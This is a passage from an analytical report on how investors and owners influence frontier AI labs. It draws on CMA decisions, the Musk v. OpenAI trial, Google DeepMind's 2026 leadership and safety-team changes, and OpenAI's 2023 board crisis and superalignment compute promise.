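Microsoft's licence and its rights over some of OpenAI's commercial plans provided the third. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The published decision does not record whether Microsoft objected. If an objection from Microsoft ended the plan, Microsoft influenced OpenAI in a way that a neutral funder would not have. In another case the decision describes, however, Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

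OpenAI also often acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and several outside investors, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. It later joined the Stargate data centre project. The CMA gave particular weight to the January 2025 changes that let OpenAI buy some of its compute from other providers. The CMA therefore assessed Microsoft's influence after it had weakened, and did not rule out that Microsoft had more power in 2023.

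OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. It first said that Microsoft had no material influence and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources among research, safety and products. In September 2024 it told the CMA about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. Both accounts suited OpenAI when it gave them, because a company under investigation benefits from looking independent, and one renegotiating with its main supplier may benefit from showing a regulator how powerful that supplier is.

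The internal documents are better evidence because they were not written for a regulator. Both companies had described some of Microsoft's consent rights to the CMA, which then found "numerous instances" in their documents that apparently did not fit that description. The details are blacked out.

TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that some critics distrusted the outcome, suspecting that the government had pressed regulators to put economic growth first. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* page shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, although the CMA had already been gathering evidence for more than a year. Political pressure might explain why the CMA stopped short of finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but not why it described Microsoft's influence so strongly,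 since a regulator looking for an excuse to close the case would have had no reason to exaggerate that influence.

### Google and Amazon at Anthropic

The CMA reached a very different view of Google's partnership with Anthropic. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), it reviewed a large number of both companies' internal documents to determine whether Google had acquired even material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seats, but a private side letter first signed in October 2022 gave it the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of this letter only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

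The documents showed frequent but mostly technical contact between Google and Anthropic. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy, or that Google was trying to influence that policy. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on a single company.

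The contrast with OpenAI supports the theory that power comes from dependence. From the same kind of evidence, the CMA found strong influence where a lab had one exclusive supplier and none where it had several. Microsoft's deals with the French lab Mistral also fit the theory, because the CMA thought they were too small to make Mistral dependent. But these are only three cases, and they differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI's commercial success with Microsoft's technology and products may have given the two companies more to argue about.

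A bigger gap is that the CMA never reached a view on Amazon, which was Anthropic's primary cloud provider. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) stops after establishing that the deal fell below the CMA's thresholds. Amazon could consult with Anthropic's managers and raise concerns about significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* also describes a right that is redacted in the full decision. Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. Such a right can discourage other buyers, who may not want to spend time on a bid that Amazon can counter.

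Amazon denied having material influence. The CMA said only that rights like these could contribute to such influence in some circumstances. Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that a new investment by Amazon might pass the turnover test that the earlier one failed.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival lab xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused the two men of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone. According to DW, he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

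The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped anyone breach a trust (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Michigan Public (2026) notes that deciding the case on timing avoided the dispute's central questions.

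The outcome therefore neither supports nor clears Microsoft. An appeals court would first consider whether Musk had missed the deadline, so even a successful appeal would not settle what Microsoft did. The trial is useful mainly for the evidence it made public.

Musk's most serious allegation was that Microsoft had "methodically entrenched itself" in OpenAI and helped engineer a "coup" against its board in November 2023 (California Insider, *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*). The defendants denied his claims and said he was suing to help xAI (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Microsoft's lawyers repeatedly reminded the jury that much of the quarrel between Musk and Altman predated the company's involvement (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*,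 2026).

Internal documents showed that Microsoft's lawyers were preparing a new company for OpenAI's departing staff by 18 November, the day after the board dismissed Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he feared a mass departure. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News. He testified that he wanted to keep the team from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI.

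This shows that Microsoft acted quickly to protect its investment, but not that it planned the board's defeat. Nadella said nobody had told him in advance about the dismissal. The CMA, which read documents from the same days, found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice and was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. Altman also consulted Microsoft about who should join the new board, but the CMA did not consider Microsoft's role decisive.

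Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about an interview in which he had described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he was talking about technology. He had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. In November 2023 he had also said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work.

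In court he stressed the opposite risk. Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire quotes him. Both statements served Microsoft's interests at the time, since it needed to reassure customers in 2023 and to look less dominant in 2026. Together they suggest that a break with OpenAI would have hurt Microsoft badly but that it had prepared for one.

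Nadella also said that he had not known of any full-time employees at OpenAI's nonprofit before March 2026. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* describes Microsoft as knowing OpenAI's commercial side thoroughly but its nonprofit hardly at all. This makes it less likely that Microsoft was deliberately steering the mission through the nonprofit board. It also fits the CMA's finding that Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff during the crisis, since an investor that the chief executive listens to may not need to know much about the board.

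### Influence over sales and over research

Nearly all the influence shown in these records was over where OpenAI sold its models, whom it worked with and who supplied it. The evidence suggests that OpenAI's research was independent. The CMA states that OpenAI "decides which models to develop and what research to pursue", and it saw examples of OpenAI developing models independently.

Microsoft's concessions also suggest that it cared more about selling access to OpenAI's models than about directing OpenAI's research. When it relaxed its control over OpenAI's compute in January 2025, it let the company build outside capacity mainly for research and training, but kept its exclusive right to host the service through which developers pay to use OpenAI's models. If Microsoft had wanted to direct OpenAI's research, giving up control over the chips used for it would have been an odd choice.

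Commercial pressure can still affect research indirectly. While Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, researchers could not use the chips that served customers. A lab in that position may cut experiments to meet demand for products, even if the supplier has no preference about which ones. The lab would face the same choice if a neutral funder provided the same number of chips, but it would be free to buy more elsewhere.

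The published records contain no example of an investor asking a lab to shorten a safety test, drop a line of research or loosen its rules on military use. This is some evidence against routine interference, because the agencies read material that employees and journalists rarely see. The evidence would be stronger if the agencies had asked for safety reviews and the minutes of launch meetings, and if the published records were not redacted. For example, the CMA's sentence about Microsoft's considerable influence as a funder names a particular subject, but the published version redacts it.

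The agencies' evidence is also old for this industry. The FTC's documents end in September 2024 and the CMA's in January 2025, before Microsoft lost most of its exclusive rights at OpenAI and before Anthropic signed most of its current compute contracts. Merger law is of little use when the investor already owns the lab. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, so a merger regulator has no further increase in control to examine.

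## Google DeepMind, a lab whose owner can change its leadership

Google has owned DeepMind outright since 2014 and can replace its head at will. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) describes how Google gradually reduced the lab's autonomy over twelve years to put AI into more products and earn more from it. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind for nearly all of that time and handed over only in August 2026. The lab therefore lost much of its autonomy without a change of leader, which suggests that the choice of leader is not the main influence on its priorities.

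### The sale and the failed bid for autonomy

Cai wrote in an earlier article that Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after Google bought it for around $650 million. Hassabis has explained that the research would need far more compute and that Google had the most.

In return, the founders reportedly obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and would not use it for military purposes. Outsiders could not check either promise because Google did not publish the board's membership or the terms of the sale. The military promise may have been a binding term or only an understanding with Larry Page, who ran Google at the time. Sundar Pichai succeeded Page as Google's chief executive in 2015.

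For years afterwards, DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for a legal structure that would give them more independence. They considered a structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had rejected their request and ended the talks.

This is unusually good evidence about independence, because the lab and its owner openly wanted different things and the owner won. It also fits resource dependence theory. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses, and the founders had already sold the company, so they could not take it to another backer.

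The lab still had freedom in practice after the refusal. Cai reports that under Hassabis it pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and that he worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Hassabis had real authority without formal authority, and he could keep it only while Google tolerated the results.

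### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean had co-founded in California in 2011. The two labs worked separately until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google's managers declared a "code red". In April 2023 Google merged them into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Fortune (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind, and reported that Dean would leave management. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the merger would also help them develop AI more safely.

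Hassabis gained hundreds of researchers and a larger claim on Google's chips, but he also became responsible for Gemini, the model Google's products would depend on. More product work followed. In June 2024, PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* relayed accounts of staff fatigue, and Hassabis said he was learning more about launching products. That October, Google also put the Gemini app team under him, according to Mobile World Live's *Google moves Gemini AI team to DeepMind*.

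Competition explains the timing of the merger better than the wishes of Hassabis or Google's shareholders do. DeepMind and Google Brain had coexisted within Google for nine years, and Google combined them within five months of ChatGPT's release. Google could respond with a merger because it owned both labs. A pension fund that had financed DeepMind might have pressed it to move faster, but would have had no second lab to merge it with.

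### The change of leadership in August 2026

In his 2023 message about the merger, Hassabis put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had founded DeepMind's deep learning team, in charge of a new board to oversee the lab's research (Google DeepMind, 2023). In June 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Reuters added that he remained DeepMind's chief technology officer and still reported to Hassabis in that job. Hassabis himself reported to Pichai.

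Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken over Gemini's development more than a year before August 2026. Four said some of the lab's other leaders lost influence after his promotion. Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to deputies soon after the project began.

Gemini briefly led its rivals in November 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it had fallen behind and Google was under pressure. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google promised in May to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits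 Google the hardest* (2026).

On 5 August, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took charge as senior vice president, without the title of chief executive. According to Pichai, quoted in 9to5Google (2026), the job covers Gemini, "Frontier AI research", and the app and developer teams. Dean left the same day to start a company with several colleagues. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

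In *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as Hassabis's own choice. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reported that he also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai gave a second reason in the same announcement, where he wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work" (quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

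Press accounts put more weight on speed. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google wanted its AI leaders in one place because running research from two continents had slowed decisions and frustrated staff. *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup* points to Hassabis's preference for long-term research over shipping products, and to Dean's political disagreements with the company. Olson, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top.

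These accounts are compatible with the official one. Hassabis had proposed an American-led body for regulating AI the month before, so his interest in policy was more than an excuse. 赵 reports in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务* that Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, thought the announcement only made official what had already happened. On that view, Google didn't need to push him out, since it had already moved much of his authority to Kavukcuoglu.

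Google chose Kavukcuoglu to succeed Hassabis, whatever the reason Hassabis left. Cai reports that Kavukcuoglu was seen inside Google as more attuned to commercial needs than Hassabis, and that he had been the lab's main contact with Google Cloud. Managers at Google Cloud expected his appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over scarce chips. The lab competes for those chips with Google Cloud's customers, including Anthropic, in which Google holds shares.

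This is close to what resource dependence theory predicts about succession. But Kavukcuoglu had spent 13 years at DeepMind, so Google did not impose an outsider on the lab. A spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy. One engineer there called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", which seems about right.

### Sergey Brin's influence

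Google co-founder Brin no longer has an executive title, but he has worked on Gemini since the company first rushed to respond to ChatGPT. In April 2026 he told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster. When asked in June how he divided the work with Kavukcuoglu, he said, "I poke and prod him and the team", according to The Straits Times. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* summarises reporting from a dozen people who thought the August changes strengthened his position.

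One of Cai's sources also said that Brin had used his standing as co-founder to push resources towards particular areas of research, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. Directing resources to that research has obvious consequences for safety. The British and American competition agencies found no comparable case of an investor choosing what OpenAI or Anthropic researched.

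The claim comes from one anonymous person, and Google declined to comment on Brin's involvement. Rival labs are pursuing the same goal without Brin, so DeepMind might have put more resources into it anyway. Still, the claim illustrates how influence works differently in a lab that a larger company owns. Brin could influence DeepMind by talking to its staff, without a contract, a board seat or a threat to withhold chips.

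### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

On 6 August Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told employees that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind to other parts of Google, according to two people who spoke to Cai. Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, having seen an internal email, that the lab's responsibility team of about 90 people was moving to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises her report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September.

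This team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. "Non-technical" would be an odd description of such a team, so it may not be one of those that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had in mind on 6 August.

The published accounts don't identify who made the decision. Because it moved staff from one Google department to another, Kavukcuoglu probably could not have made it alone. Pichai oversees both departments and presumably approved it.

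Staff told managers they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions concern that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better at shaping safety across all its models and products.

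The worry about access looks well founded, partly because Pichai once made the same argument. In April 2024 he moved Google's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as he wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*. If being close to the models helped safety staff in 2024, moving them away in 2026 makes their work harder, because testers who hear about a new model late have less time to find its dangers and less chance of changing it.

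The effect on independence is harder to judge. If the team had stayed, it would have worked under Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for releasing Gemini. Global affairs has no launch date to meet, so its managers may be freer to support an objection. But they have to defend Google before governments, and an alarming test result could make that more difficult.

The team's influence depends largely on whether it can still stop a launch. In July 2026 Helen King, the lab's vice president of responsibility, said that Google would not launch a model that reached a critical level of dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). King also co-chaired an internal council that, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, reviews the lab's projects against Google's AI principles. A seat on that council or a veto over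 releases would matter more to the team than its place on an organisation chart, but Google has not said publicly whether the team keeps either.

In a discouraging precedent, Google moved an earlier ethics team, known as RESIN, into the compliance unit of global affairs in 2022. Google called this "more centralized governance", and some members worried about the effect on their work. RESIN had stopped the release of image and voice generators that people could have used to make deepfakes. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported in early 2024 that Google had since broken up the team. Kavukcuoglu did not run that part of Google, so the repetition seems to reflect Google's habits more than the lab's new leader.

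### Which changes came before the new leader

The table lists the main changes in the lab's priorities since 2023 and two changes at Google that affected the lab. It also lists who was in charge of the staff concerned in each case.

| Date | Change | In charge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google's researchers must hold back papers until products use the findings | Jeff Dean, at Google Research |
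| Early 2024 | DeepMind forms a new safety and alignment organisation | Hassabis |
| April 2024 | Google moves its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind | Hassabis |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | Hassabis |
| April 2026 | Google lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks | Hassabis |
| June and July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its release dates | Hassabis |
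| September 2026 | The responsibility team moves to global affairs | Kavukcuoglu |
| November 2026 | Google begins to drop its lifetime ban on criticism from new contracts | Kavukcuoglu |

Six of the eight came before Kavukcuoglu took over, which is evidence against the new leader having caused them. That evidence is weakened by the fact that he was already directing Gemini by the summer of 2025. But the publication rule, the two safety reorganisations of 2024 and the end of the weapons pledge all came before his promotion that June.

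#### The weapons pledge

Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. It removed both promises from its AI principles in February 2025. Google (2025) now sums up the principles as "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress".

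Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that explained the decision. He and his co-author cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Hassabis had reportedly obtained a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind. He may have changed his mind, but he was also an Alphabet employee, and if he disagreed, he could do little except object in private or resign.

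In May 2024, about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of the lab, asked Google to end its military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. When Google agreed in April 2026 that the Pentagon could use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal after trying for months to change the company's position from inside and seeking Dean's help, Nolan reports.

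OpenAI, which no larger company owns, signed a similar deal, so a lab doesn't need a corporate parent to accept military work. Competition for government business explains Google's decision at least as well as ownership does. But the labs still had a choice despite this competition, since Anthropic kept its limits on military use.

Ownership mattered because Google signed the contract and DeepMind had no legal right to withhold its models. If Google had granted the autonomy that the founders wanted, DeepMind could have refused, although Hassabis's blog post makes it doubtful that he would have.

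#### Publication

Competition best explains the publication rule. In February 2023 Dean told Google's researchers that OpenAI had kept up with them by reading their papers. From then on, they could publish only after Google had turned the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Until then he had run the department rather like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. A lab with neutral funding would have had the same reason to stop helping a rival, though it might not have made publication wait for an owner's products.

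New contracts later dropped the ban on criticism, a change in the opposite direction, but this followed the staff petition, so employees deserve more of the credit than Kavukcuoglu does.

#### Safety teams

DeepMind's safety work gained staff in 2024. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* describes how the lab formed a safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, including a new team for artificial general intelligence. Pichai transferred the Responsible AI teams to the lab soon after. The 90-person team's departure in 2026 is therefore the one clear reversal that coincided with the change of leader.

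Even here, the owner's decisions explain the transfers better than the change of leader does. Pichai ordered the transfer into the lab and probably approved the one out of it. Kavukcuoglu, the new leader, may have welcomed the second transfer if he wanted to concentrate on Gemini, but no public evidence shows that he asked for it. Competition doesn't explain either transfer well, because a team of testers costs little compared with the $205 billion that Google planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

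#### Product deadlines

The missed deadlines helped to cause the change of leadership rather than resulting from it. According to Cai, Google held Gemini 3.5 Pro back because internal tests showed that it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding, so the delays aren't evidence of caution either. Engineers blamed an earlier failure to give coding enough priority, and one told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up. Staff at an independent company in the same position would probably have felt similar pressure.

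### What four months can show

The August changes have already made it easier for Google to steer the lab. Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions, the responsibility team is under a different department, and several of the people best placed to resist Google's managers have left or stepped back.

It is too early to know how Google will use that power. The first models released since August are poor evidence because work on them began under Hassabis. Google said in the summer that it was already training Gemini 4, and Artificial Analysis tested it less than three months after Hassabis stepped aside (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026). Kavukcuoglu had been running Gemini throughout, so a faster release schedule wouldn't reveal much about the effect of his new title.

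Research outside Gemini is a better indicator of whether the lab is narrowing. Three people told Cai that some staff under the leaders who left in August had been unusually free to do work unrelated to training the model. Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. If most of those projects have closed by the end of 2027 while Hassabis's scientific work continues, the lab will have narrowed in the way his staff feared. Similar cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic would suggest that competition was the cause.

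The effect on safety will take longer to see. Outsiders rarely learn that a team has stopped a launch, and almost never learn that it would have stopped one if it had seen the model sooner. A few ordinary releases wouldn't show whether the responsibility team works well or managers ignore it. It will be tested more seriously when it finds a serious danger in a model that is already late. Google also has a reason to be careful while its British staff seek a union and the press is watching.

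## Leadership changes at OpenAI and other labs

Google could replace DeepMind's head because it owned the lab, but a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in November 2023, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on it. The board had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so that month, but within five days it agreed to take him back. The episode is the most direct test so far of whether a lab's formal controls hold when its staff and investors both oppose the board's decision.

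### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Brockman off the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

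Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, he says he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He got one only after several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

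The memo relied heavily on Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of its screenshots. Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He testified that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is, and that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

Toner described the decision in similar terms at the trial in 2026, saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

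The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached that judgement.

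Trust and safety were harder to separate than the summary suggests. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Some directors doubted they could rely on what Altman told them about safety, though the company's board was probably not trying to stop a particular launch. None of these accounts gives Microsoft's influence as a reason for the dismissal.

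### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

Murati became interim chief executive on the Friday. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, a view he disagreed with.

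That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have led the combined company. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that practical obstacles raised by Anthropic ended the talks almost immediately. In a reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and disputed that the other directors had supported a merger.

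On Sunday night the board rejected Altman again and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes at length, they said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. They demanded that the board appoint two new independent directors, reinstate Altman and Brockman, and that all the existing directors then resign. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did so to try to save the company.

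Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares from employees and other holders. The Information reported that, after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman back. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put the planned purchase at up to $1 billion, possibly more, at a valuation of $86 billion. If the 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average.

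Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The old board won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished the investigation.

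### Microsoft's part in choosing the new board

Text messages from that Tuesday show that Microsoft had a say in choosing the directors. According to GeekWire, Altman, who held no position at OpenAI that day, discussed candidates with Nadella and two of Nadella's senior colleagues at Microsoft. Nadella later testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI appointed the following March.

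Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky" a choice. Altman asked his contacts at Microsoft whether they would accept him, and Summers joined OpenAI's board anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Nadella's suggestions.

Microsoft's objections to Greene and Gordon are unusually clear evidence of a strategic investor pursuing its own interests. A pension fund would have had no reason to care whether a director had once worked with Google or Amazon. But nobody has shown that either candidate would have joined the board if Microsoft had not objected.

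Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". He was not being hostile to safety research, but an investor who helps choose directors for their steadiness will probably get a board less willing to dismiss a chief executive.

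Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer's seat on the new board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

### Who reversed the board's decision

The staff probably contributed most to Altman's return. Investors had been pressing for it all weekend, and the board still appointed Shear on Sunday night. The main changes between then and Tuesday were the staff's letter and Microsoft's offer. The board could have ignored investors for months, but it couldn't have run the lab if 97% of the employees had left.

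Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Many people would sign a letter but hesitate to give up a salary, and Microsoft could offer all of them jobs, chips and the rights to use OpenAI's existing technology. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the offer raised OpenAI's loss from a break and lowered Microsoft's. Without it, some employees would still have left, since rivals were recruiting them that weekend. The Irish Times reported that Salesforce's chief executive had offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. But the staff would have scattered among several companies, and fewer might have been willing to go.

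OpenAI's other investors wanted Altman back at least as much as Microsoft did. Thrive led the effort, some venture capital firms considered suing the board, and the early investor Vinod Khosla called on Shear to quit. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have gained a research team, so Nadella could say that he would support Altman at either company. Thrive and Khosla, however, would have been left with shares in an almost empty OpenAI.

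The directors made their own position worse by not warning their largest partner in good time and not explaining themselves afterwards. Nadella said he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. Employees who might have sympathised with the board had little reason to accept the risk to their jobs and shares. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

A lab funded only by financial investors would probably have faced the same revolt, since Thrive and Khosla were financial investors and also pushed for Altman's return. But Microsoft, as a technology company, could hire the staff, which a pension fund could not have done. This made the board's defeat faster and more certain, but it was not why people wanted Altman back. The British regulator similarly viewed Microsoft as influential but not as driving events.

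### The promise of 20% of compute

Three directors who had been willing to overrule Altman lost their seats in the crisis, and Sutskever, the person best placed to defend long-term safety research, lost influence. He and Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which the company had set up in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, spread over four years.

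In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's superintelligence safety team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing resources promised in 2023, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. In August, in response to later questions, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differed from the 2023 promise, which was for research on superintelligence, because it could also cover routine safety work on products that OpenAI was about to sell.

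The original promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. If OpenAI refused to provide even that much, the chip shortage only partly explains the refusal.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft may have contributed, because Microsoft's exclusive contract made it hard for OpenAI to buy chips elsewhere for its researchers. But no public evidence shows that Microsoft asked OpenAI to put its products ahead of this research.

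### Leike's resignation and the end of his team

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Leike criticised OpenAI openly, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (CBS News, *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

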